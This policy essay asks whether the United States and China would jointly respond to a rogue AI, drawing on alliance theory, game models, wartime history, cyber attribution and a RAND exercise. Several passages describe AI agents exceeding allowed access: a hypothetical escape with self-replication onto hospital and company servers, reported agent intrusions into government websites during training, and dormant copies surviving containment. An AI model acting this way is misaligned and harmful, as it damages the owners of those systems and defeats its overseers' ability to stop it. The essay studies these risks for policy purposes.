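# Would rival great powers cooperate against a rogue AI?

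## What a joint response to a rogue AI would require

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and of every government, with no human directing it. It is an open question whether rival great powers, above all the United States and China, would act together against one. No rogue AI has yet threatened two great powers at once, so the evidence comes mostly from older dangers that rivals faced together, including nuclear accidents, terrorism and epidemics, and from US-Chinese dealings over AI.

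Suppose an AI company is testing a new model, which runs as several thousand agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Some agents escape the test environment, break into servers at a hospital group in Ohio, a shipping firm in Ningbo and a university in Frankfurt, and start running copies of themselves there. When an administrator deletes one copy, others turn up elsewhere. Neither Washington nor Beijing ordered this, and the company badly wants it to stop. At first, officials in both capitals see only that someone very capable has broken into networks in their countries.

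Something similar has happened on a small scale. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, apologised because its models had entered Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues traced related activity through the public records of a web-scanning service and found three attempts to hack data providers in the United States and Australia, none apparently successful. The agents were working on ordinary look-up tasks and turned to hacking when simpler methods failed. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more failed attempts, on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national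 archive.

Some researchers object to the word "rogue" for these incidents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents did what their training had rewarded, inside test environments with very lax security. That seems fair. The agents did things OpenAI did not want, but they did them to complete tasks OpenAI had set, so they are a borderline case at most. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, described a worse case. If a system found a way to run on outside hardware, with someone else paying the bill or nobody noticing, its developer would be unable to unplug it.

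### Loss of control and containment

Loss of control occurs when humans can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system, but official and scholarly definitions vary in breadth. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Under the loosest definitions, a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails counts as a loss of control, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events. The evaluation group Apollo Research searched AI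 research and other safety-critical industries for a common definition clear enough to act on and found none, according to its *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

The incident with OpenAI's agents in Australia might count as a loss of control on a loose reading of the term, but it plainly does not on the strict one. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether they had promised to report it.

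The *International AI Safety Report* also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works to undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people's control weakens because they rely too heavily on AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a similar line between adversarial and accidental cases. His accidental cases include large numbers of agents that interact faster than any human can follow, though none of them intends to escape. Disconnecting these agents from each other stops the problem. A rogue AI is an active, adversarial case, and it adapts to whatever its opponents do.

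Containment means stopping a rogue AI from spreading by isolating or shutting down the computers and networks it uses. It targets the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that Gruetzemacher says an advanced system needs to survive at global scale. His measures rise with the severity of the incident, from closer monitoring and the isolation of particular machines, through cutting off networks and computing power, to shutting down electricity grids and accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. A contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, so containment must be followed by what Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation before anything is switched back on. He argues that lifting containment without this step would restore the original threat.

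Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are the systems most likely to need such treatment. To escape and stay free, a system would have to hide its actions, plan over long periods and evade people trying to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, before that summer's incidents, found only rudimentary forms of these abilities, mostly in laboratory settings.

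### Attacks with people behind them

On a victim's network, a rogue AI may look exactly like an attack run by people, but there may be no one who can call it off. If a state uses AI agents to attack its rival, the rival can threaten it, bargain with it or retaliate. If criminals or terrorists do so, police in either country can look for suspects, and both governments face a familiar kind of enemy. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of short essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security, addresses attacks by criminals and terrorists. It proposes common safety guidelines, exchanges of information about people who try to misuse AI, and emergency lines between the two governments.

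Only some of this would carry over to a rogue AI, which has no commander to deter and no gang to arrest. A terrorist group is foreign to both governments, but a rogue AI may well have come from a laboratory in one of the two countries. The other country would then have someone to blame, even if nobody intended harm.

The line between a rogue AI and an attack directed by a person can blur. The *International AI Safety Report* considers the possibility that someone deliberately instructs a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of it. This is an attack directed by a person as long as that person can steer the system, which becomes a rogue AI once they no longer can.

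### Why the question centres on two states

Kyle Chan observes in the Brookings collection that American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the world's top models. The most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. A rogue AI is therefore most likely to originate in one of them. If it needs a great deal of computing power, most of what it could use will be under American or Chinese control, and the engineers who know the model best will probably live in one of the two countries.

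The United States has far more AI computing power than China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing performance, because it relies on weaker chips and faces American export controls. It has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Those 60 or so sites represent only about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, so even if both governments could inspect every one of them, they would miss the many chips in smaller facilities.

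Other countries matter too. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. Russia matters less for its frontier models than for its nuclear weapons and its capable state hackers, whom officials elsewhere would be quick to suspect. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, argues that a purely bilateral effort would leave malicious users free to move to the least regulated systems. Escaped agents could likewise take refuge in any country with servers.

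### The tasks

In the imagined case, American and Chinese officials would have six things to do.

1. Recognise the threat. Someone in each government has to conclude that an AI system is out of control and that this is an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments have no common framework for analysing such events and that no clear thresholds exist for when one should set off an emergency response. Official bodies also look for different things. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out.

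2. Agree on its source. Both capitals need to know which model this is and whether anyone is directing it, and their answers have to be compatible. Chan warns that an attacker may disguise an operation so that it seems to come from another country. The research organisation RAND has run crisis exercises on this problem.

3. Make contact. An official in Washington has to reach one in Beijing who has authority and understands the subject, possibly within hours. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel, a line for warnings about serious AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

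4. Share warnings and technical data. Even between friends this can go badly. Australia's prime minister said that his government learned of the OpenAI breaches almost three months after they occurred, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Useful data would include the signs that give a copy away, the machines it has used and any weakness in the model. Much of that is also what a competitor would most like to have.

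5. Act on one's own territory. American authorities would deal with the servers in Ohio and Chinese authorities with those in Ningbo. Gruetzemacher, who otherwise leaves geopolitics aside, observes that a system entrenched across borders forces a choice between coordinating with other countries and violating their sovereignty.

6. Refrain from exploiting the other's weakness. A country that has switched off data centres and cut parts of its network is poorer and half blind until it recovers. Its rival would have to forgo the chance to spy, to move troops or to pull ahead in AI while the other side's clusters were dark.

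The tasks need not come in this order. China could clear the Ningbo servers regardless of whose agents were on them, and Gruetzemacher thinks containment should be able to work even when detection and verification work badly. Sharing technical data is harder to separate from the question of where the AI came from, because a side that hands over details of the model admits to knowing it.

### Three degrees of cooperation

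The two governments could cooperate to different degrees. In a full alliance, they would pool their information, plan the shutdowns together and perhaps let each other's specialists into sensitive facilities. In parallel action, each would clean up its own networks according to an agreed plan or timetable and pass on warnings, but keep the other side out. Mere restraint would require only that neither attacked the other or took advantage of the crisis. They could do this without communicating, so it would not count as a joint response, which consists of measures that states take together or in agreed parallel.

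Writers who favour cooperation usually propose modest forms of it. Chan proposes that the two countries "coordinate or even cooperate", which treats coordination as the less ambitious step. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the collection, would start with each country adopting similar safety practices on its own, and build from there.

How much cooperation would be enough depends on the AI system. If each country can find and remove every copy on its own soil, restraint on both sides might be enough. If copies survive in one country and can return to the other, each government's safety depends on how thoroughly its rival has removed them, and each will want a way to check. A forecast that the great powers "would cooperate" could therefore be right about restraint but wrong about the closer cooperation that the situation required.

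### Two expectations

Many expect a shared danger to override the rivalry. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. He cites action on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation as cases in which states with opposed world views cooperated. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, starts from both countries' interest in human survival. He proposes that they draw up common indicators of dangerous behaviour in AI models and jointly track agents that malicious groups release, and he describes himself as cautiously hopeful. On this view, governments compete because they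 expect to gain from it, and they would have little to gain from competing when an AI threatens them both.

The opposite expectation is that rivalry would distort how governments judge the danger. Officials would have to identify the threat from broken servers, partial evidence and a message from a government they distrust. If they already believed the other side was hostile, they could take the intrusion for its work, the warning for a trick and the request to shut down data centres for an attempt to win the AI race. Greminger himself quotes President Trump on that race: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while President Xi Jinping has stressed that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Zheng, who supports cooperation, says the first official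 US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive partly because the two sides perceived the threat differently.

People who expect rival powers to cooperate and people who don't can both accept that each government would rather survive than lose control to an AI. They disagree about whether officials on both sides would recognise the AI as a common danger while it could still be contained.

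## When a common threat gives rivals a reason to join forces

The best-known version of the hopeful view comes from Ronald Reagan. On a walk during the 1985 Geneva summit, he asked the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help the United States if aliens attacked it. Gorbachev was puzzled but said it would, as the social psychologist Felicitas Flade recounts in an article for SPSP, an association of psychologists. Two years later, Reagan told the United Nations that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" in the face of an alien threat. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* opens its discussion of enemies who become allies with this remark. A rogue AI would be more like Reagan's aliens than most dangers are, but unlike with aliens, one power might suspect the other of having built it.

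### Which threat is greater

Traditional theories of the balance of power hold that states band together against whichever state is strongest. Stephen Walt's *The origins of alliances* argues that they band together against whichever is most threatening. In his account, a state's threat depends on its overall power, its nearness, its ability to attack and what others believe about its intentions. Walt drew on diplomatic history and a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. He found that states were more likely to join forces against a threatening power than to side with it, and that ideology mattered relatively little. If he is right, communist rule in Beijing need not stop the United States and China from working together against a shared threat.

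On this theory, officials in Washington would compare the rogue AI with China, and officials in Beijing would compare it with the United States. The AI might look very dangerous on two of Walt's criteria, proximity and offensive capability, because distance means little on a network and a capable system could attack almost anything connected to one. Its power and intentions would be much harder to judge, particularly while officials were still unsure whether a rival government was behind it. Each side has spent decades studying the other's missiles and warships, so early in a crisis the rival could easily seem the greater threat.

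In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024), like Greminger and Wong, sees the two countries' shared interest in survival as a reason to cooperate. But Brakel, then policy director at the Future of Life Institute, also warns that a great power might attack first if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. The essay describes two dangers, an AI that nobody controls and an AI that the rival controls. Officials who fear the rival's AI more could accept much of what Brakel says and still want to race.

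A common threat also changes how much each side needs the other. De Jaegher (2021), in *Common-Enemy Effects*, reviews game-theoretic explanations for why a shared enemy increases cooperation. One is that the threat makes each player's contribution more critical, so each has more to lose by leaving the work to others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, observe that rivals work together on risks that neither can manage alone, and mention American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. With a rogue AI, the need might be unequal. Because the United States leads in computing power, American officials might think they could deal with most of the problem by themselves.

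### The stag hunt

Two governments can both want joint action and still fail to take it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, but a hunter who expects someone to leave should go after a rabbit himself. In a game with this structure, called a stag hunt, each side does best to join if the other joins and to hold back if it doesn't.

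Jervis lists several reasons why a hunter might doubt his companions. One may have misunderstood the plan, be unable to resist a rabbit, or distrust someone else in the group. Talking about these doubts can make matters worse, because the others then expect the doubter to leave.

Cooperation between states is also difficult because leaders cannot bind their successors, so a partner that is sincere today may not be later. States also try to control land and resources beyond their borders to protect what they have, which alarms their neighbours. And they face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but before the First World War that navy also left German trade and colonies vulnerable to British attack. Software that can break into foreign servers and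 delete a rogue AI would create the same problem, since a state could also use it to attack its rival's servers.

Officials may not consider the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but not if neither did, and it recommended building.

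According to Jervis, states are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual cooperation, gain less from exploiting a partner and lose more if both sides fail to cooperate. It also helps if they lose less when a partner lets them down, and if each has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. A severe threat increases the loss from mutual failure. But it can also increase the loss from being let down, which Jervis considers the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today will probably catch a rabbit alone rather than help his companions hunt a stag, even if he prefers venison and trusts them. So whether a graver danger favours cooperation depends on whether either side thinks it can save itself alone.

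Some scholars think political scientists have relied too heavily on stories like the stag hunt. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the stag hunt is usually an inadequate model of international conflict, and that better models would address how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. This complaint is fair in the case of a rogue AI, because a joint response would consist of many promises made over days or months, and each side would want to know whether the other was keeping them.

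### Relative gains

Suppose both hunters stay at their posts, but one will get most of the meat. Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that scholars who were optimistic about international institutions had misunderstood this problem of unequal gains. States have nobody to protect them, so they worry that a partner who gains more today will be a more dangerous enemy later. This concern about relative gains can lead a state to refuse an arrangement that would make it much better off.

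Grieco put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992) sets out and criticises in *Neo-institutional realism*. A state values an arrangement at V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds the gap between the two payoffs. In Lieshout's example, a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, the arrangement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and the state barely accepts. If k were 0.8, it would refuse and give up a gain of 25.

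Lieshout objects that Grieco leaves out what happens to a state that refuses. A government may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance, but it will still join if this prevents its certain destruction by a common enemy. In an AI emergency, American officials would have to compare the results of working with China with the damage a rogue AI would do if the two countries failed to contain it, not with life before the outbreak.

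Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states but matter much less as more states take part, or if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by holding back whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both joined. Cooperation between the United States and China is harder because they are only two states, but a shared catastrophe looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which makes cooperation easier.

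Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to a fixed preference for outdoing others. Governments should care most about a gap when the other side could use it against them. A list of machines that a rogue AI has infected gives a rival little lasting advantage, but the inner workings of a frontier model might give it a large one. Bucknall and colleagues draw a similar distinction within AI safety research. Working together on some of it could improve a rival's AI or expose secrets, but they think methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, may be comparatively safe areas for cooperation.

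In Grieco, Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case altogether. He found Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons why states might be sensitive to gaps in gains.

### An illustrative example

An example with invented numbers helps show how severity, trust and rivalry interact. Two governments each decide whether to join a campaign against a threat without knowing what the other will do.

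| | Ordinary threat | Catastrophic threat |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 8 each | 8 each |
| Only one joins | Joiner 0, other side 5 | Joiner −20, other side −15 |
| Both hold back | 3 each | −20 each |

Against the ordinary threat, if the other side joins with probability p, joining is worth 8p on average and holding back is worth 5p + 3(1 − p). Joining is therefore better if p is above 0.5, so each government needs to think that the other is more likely than not to join.

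Now suppose that each government cares about relative gains and so subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own. (This ranks the outcomes just as Grieco's formula does, with r equal to k/(1 + k).) Joint action is now worth 8 − 8r to each side, and a lone joiner gets −5r. A government that holds back gets 5 if the other side joins and 3 − 3r if it does not. Joining is the better choice only if p is above (3 + 2r)/(6 − 6r). At r = 0.2, that threshold is about 0.71. At r = 0.375, it reaches 1. Above that value of r, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would rather hold back even if it knew the other would join.

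The same calculation for the catastrophic threat gives a threshold of 5r/(23 − 23r). If the governments do not care about relative gains, any chance that the other side will join is enough. At r = 0.5, a 22% chance is enough, though that level of rivalry would have ruled out joint action against the ordinary threat.

But the governments may not know which column of the table applies. A government with r = 0.5 that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and otherwise expects an ordinary threat, would need to be about 79% sure that its rival would join. If it put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, it would not join even if it were sure that its rival would. Even a government that is certain of the catastrophe would expect to act alone if it thought its rival was unconvinced, and a lone joiner ends up worse off than its rival. In this example, severity can outweigh rivalry, but only if both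 governments believe the threat is severe and each thinks that the other does.

This calculation also applies only if no country can escape alone. Suppose a country could cut itself off from the world's networks and be sure of a payoff of 3, while a country that joined without its partner still got −20. Joining would then require 82% confidence in the other side, even if neither cared about relative gains. The country would be in the same position as Jervis's starving hunter when he sees a rabbit. Governments that trust their own firewalls may therefore be harder to recruit than governments that know they are exposed.

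Nobody can measure r for a real government. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) also argues that simple games of this kind cannot settle the debate, because a sceptic can always reinterpret the payoffs as relative gains.

### Experiments on common enemies

Since the 1940s, psychologists have been testing whether a shared threat brings hostile groups together. Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* described experiments at American summer camps with boys aged about 11 and 12 who had not met before. The researchers divided them into groups, then had the groups compete in tournaments for attractive prizes. The groups were soon calling each other names, fighting and raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not help, and the boys used them for more abuse.

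In the 1949 experiment, the researchers gave the groups a common enemy, which united them. Sherif dropped this method from the 1954 experiment because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. Instead, he gave the groups goals that neither could reach alone. The boys had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film and fix the only vehicle that could fetch their food. They cooperated each time, but hostility between the groups declined only after a series of these tasks. This is discouraging if Washington and Beijing have to start with the emergency itself.

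Flade's own experiments, described in the SPSP article, looked at how people sort each other into groups. Participants saw statements by different speakers about either a neutral topic or a common threat, such as terrorism or disease, and later tried to remember who had said what. When speakers had discussed a common threat, participants were less likely to mix up people of the same race or sex, which suggests they were paying less attention to those categories. Israeli Jewish and Arab participants also categorised each other less when they had a common enemy. This effect on perception is real, but it doesn't show that people would trust a rival's account of a cyberattack.

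In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, Barclay and Benard (2020) had 120 people play 20 rounds of a game in groups of three. In each round the group might fail and lose its earnings, and players could reduce that risk by paying into a common fund. For each percentage point of extra perceived threat, players contributed another 0.24% of their money. They also gave about 7 percentage points more when the instructions described the danger as competition from rival firms than when they described it as bankruptcy in an uncertain economy, although the game was the same. The difference seemed to disappear when the threat was very high. Whether officials saw a rogue AI as an enemy or as something more like a flood might therefore matter most early on, before the threat seemed very high.

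The same players could pay to make the threat look bigger or smaller to the others. On average, players with more money exaggerated it in all 20 rounds, and players with less money did so in 19. The exaggeration led the others to contribute more. A government that receives an alarming message from its rival therefore has good reason to wonder whether the rival is exaggerating.

People also respond differently depending on who they think is in danger. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) reviews games in which players either keep their money or contribute it to their group. In some versions, contributions also hurt an opposing group. When the instructions presented this conflict as a threat to the group, the conflict raised contributions among cooperative-minded players from 33% to 55%. When the instructions presented it as a threat to each player individually,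 contributions fell from 61% to 31%. Weisel and Zultan also note that charitable giving in the United States generally rises after mass shootings but falls in the places directly affected. If governments behave similarly, each might help against a danger to humanity but focus on itself once its own power stations began to fail.

A common enemy can also deepen distrust. Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, recruited 1,670 American Republicans and Democrats. Some read an article about Russia, Iran and China conspiring against the United States, while others read about the Fourth of July or about ancient drawings. They then estimated what share of recent immigrants had a college education, saw an estimate that supposedly came from a member of the other party, and could revise their answer to improve their chance of a bonus. The article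 about the conspiracy made no significant difference to Democrats. Republicans who had read it were less willing to learn from the supposed Democrat than Republicans who had read about the drawings. Republicans who took part after American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani in January 2020 were even less willing.

Jahani and colleagues suggest that, when hostility is already high, a reminder of the enemy can lead people to think their rivals are on its side. A government could easily think this if a rogue AI came from its rival's laboratory. The evidence comes from schoolboys, students and online volunteers, whereas governments have intelligence agencies and professional diplomats. Still, some of the volunteers used less of the information they were given, even though they had a financial incentive to use it.

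### Two wartime alliances

The alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany is the standard example of enemies who joined forces. It formed only after Germany attacked the Soviet Union. In August 1939, Stalin signed a pact with Hitler, and Soviet troops occupied eastern Poland a few weeks later. In April 1941, Winston Churchill warned Stalin about German troop movements. Stalin had similar warnings from his own spies, but he suspected Britain of trying to drag him into the war. Germany invaded on 22 June. That evening Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, promised the Soviet Union help, and in July the two governments agreed that neither would make a separate peace.

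The invasion showed that the threat was real more thoroughly than any warning could, but it left open the worry that a rival would gain more from cooperation. Harry Truman, then a senator, said that the United States should help whichever of Germany and the Soviet Union was losing, so that they would kill as many of each other as possible, although he did not want Hitler to win. President Roosevelt chose to help Stalin, and over the war the United States sent the Soviet Union roughly $11 billion in supplies, including hundreds of thousands of trucks and jeeps, even though many in Washington expected it to be a rival afterwards. This is roughly what Lieshout would predict, because Stalin's gains mattered less when Hitler was close to winning.

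The allies kept a great deal from each other. The Americans and the British told Stalin nothing about the atomic bomb until July 1945, when he already knew about it from his spies. Britain passed on some intelligence from decoded German messages but disguised the source. Stalin restricted Western officers' access to his front. In the summer of 1944, he refused for weeks to let Western aircraft supplying the Polish rising in Warsaw land on Soviet airfields. Yet the allies still coordinated their main offensives. Soviet forces launched a huge offensive that June, about two weeks after the Normandy landings, as Stalin had promised. The allies mostly fought on separate fronts, and their cooperation was closer to parallel action than to a full alliance with pooled secrets.

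The alliance against Hitler did not last long after his defeat. Within days of the German surrender in May 1945, the United States cut back its aid shipments to the Soviet Union. By the end of the month, British planners had, at Churchill's request, drafted a plan for war against the Soviets. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

The Chinese case is less encouraging. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government and Mao Zedong's Communists had been fighting a civil war since 1927. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Chiang decided to defeat the Communists before dealing with the Japanese. He reportedly compared the Japanese to a disease of the skin and the Communists to a disease of the heart. In Walt's terms, he considered the Communists the greater threat, and he held that view for five years despite the threat from Japan. In December 1936, two of his own commanders kidnapped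 him to make him stop the civil war. The two parties announced a united front in September 1937, after Japan had launched a full-scale invasion.

The Communists formally put their troops under the government's command but kept their own officers and territory. By 1939, Nationalist troops were blockading the main Communist base. In January 1941, while Japan still occupied much of eastern China, they surrounded a Communist column of about 9,000 people and killed or captured most of them. The front survived in name, and both parties went on fighting Japan. But after the United States entered the war in December 1941, each had more reason to save its strength for fighting the other. Japan surrendered in August 1945, and full-scale civil war had resumed by the following summer.

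The Chinese front may have done worse partly because the Communists and Nationalists both wanted to govern China. Any district the Communists took from the Japanese was one the Nationalists would have to win back. Soviet and Western armies, by contrast, did not meet until the last weeks of the war in Europe. American and Chinese officials fighting a rogue AI would also work mostly on their own territory, which should help. But their companies compete for the lead in AI, and a long shutdown could change who holds it. The pressure to hold something back for that contest would grow once the worst seemed over, even if dormant copies of the AI remained on machines in both countries.

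## Telling a rogue AI from an attack by a rival

A government whose power stations are failing and whose networks are full of unfamiliar software may not know for weeks who is responsible, whereas Stalin and Chiang Kai-shek knew who had invaded them. Until it knows, it cannot tell whether to work with its rival or prepare to fight it. Attribution, which means establishing who or what carried out an attack and with what confidence, is already difficult when the attackers are people.

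### How investigators trace an attack

Investigators usually begin with technical traces, including the malicious software, the servers that controlled it, the hours the operators worked and any habits that recur from earlier attacks. Hacking groups reuse code and suppliers, so a match can point to a group investigators already know. But anyone can copy code, and attackers routinely work through machines they have broken into or rented under false names. An investigator who follows the trail through four countries may need a court order or a foreign government's help in each.

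Intelligence agencies can sometimes bypass this trail by intercepting messages, recruiting informants or breaking into the attackers' own networks. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures within about a month, but many outside experts doubted the evidence it published. The New York Times then reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks for years. Such evidence is often the most convincing and the hardest to share, because showing it reveals how the agency got it. American officials could therefore be quite sure who was behind an attack but unwilling to show Beijing their evidence.

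Motive narrows the list of suspects, but it can mislead. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks, and some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

Even after weeks of work, investigators reach a judgement rather than proof. American intelligence agencies attach low, moderate or high confidence to their findings and can disagree about the same evidence, as they have over the origin of COVID-19. Leaders must then decide whether to name the culprit, which may take longer than the investigation. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted hospitals and companies around the world in May 2017.

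### A false flag at the Olympics

In a false flag operation, the attacker makes the attack look like someone else's work. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software knocked out the Games' website and the stadium's Wi-Fi, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Within days, researchers had found similarities between this program, which they named Olympic Destroyer, and the work of Russian, North Korean and Chinese hackers.

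The best clue pointed to North Korea. Programs often contain a hidden record of the tools that built them, and the record in part of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers. In March, researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that the record didn't fit the rest of the program and that someone had copied it from Lazarus.

By then, American intelligence officials had told the Washington Post anonymously that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia had a motive, because the International Olympic Committee had barred Russian athletes from competing under their own flag after a doping scandal. In October 2020, 32 months after the ceremony, the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks.

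The forgery eventually failed, but it held up for about as long as a serious crisis might last. It also made genuine evidence less useful, because investigators who know that attackers copy each other's fingerprints have to question every fingerprint they find.

### What a rogue AI adds

A rogue AI would probably break into many machines and lie low, gathering passwords and computing power. That would look very much like Chinese state hacking to American officials. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been hiding in the networks of American power, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. The hackers had stolen little of value to ordinary spies, and the agencies concluded that they were preparing for sabotage in a future war.

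Its infrastructure would not help investigators much either. An escaped system could rent servers through small suppliers or take over other people's cloud accounts, so the trail would lead to uninvolved customers. It would have no regular working hours from which to infer a time zone. Its programs might resemble the work of several known groups, even if it did not intend to frame any of them, because it would have learned from published code and from security companies' reports on past attacks.

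Even if investigators proved that an AI had carried out a cyberattack, a rival government could still be behind it. Just Security describes an operation in which Chinese actors used a coding agent from the American company Anthropic to automate 80 to 90% of the work. Investigators would therefore need to find out which model carried out the attack, who was running it and whether anyone had told it to attack. Knowing where the model was made would not be enough, because China could be using an American model, or a Chinese model could be acting without anyone's instructions.

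A government caught attacking its rival could claim that one of its laboratories had lost control of an experimental AI. Governments have long blamed hackers whom they supposedly do not control, though a hacker could come forward to contradict them. In June 2017, President Vladimir Putin denied that the Russian state had interfered in foreign elections but said that patriotic Russians might have acted on their own. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) includes the ease of using such proxies, and the difficulty of signalling intent, among the features of conflict in cyberspace.

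Vishal Misra's objection to the word "rogue" also applies to this excuse. Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reject the word too. Rejecting it is sensible when assigning blame, since a country whose laboratory lets an AI loose should answer for it.

During a crisis, the government under attack mostly needs to know whether its rival wants the attack to stop. If the rival lost control of its AI by accident, it can send engineers who know the model and has every reason to do so. But a rival that ordered the attack will also claim to have lost control, and the engineers it sends will achieve nothing. This does the most harm to a government that really has lost control, because its rival has heard the same claim used as an excuse before, or expects to, and is less likely to believe it.

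### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes how American officials and analysts reasoned about such a crisis in a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group was all officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

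In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. An intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world but could not identify the attacker, and the players had to advise the president without that information.

All four groups discussed who was most likely to be responsible, because their advice depended on it. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

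Players thought the United States could not rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation against a rogue AI loose in both countries' networks. A wrong guess about the source of the attack would also be hard to undo, since mobilising against China in the first week would make Chinese officials less willing to help in the second.

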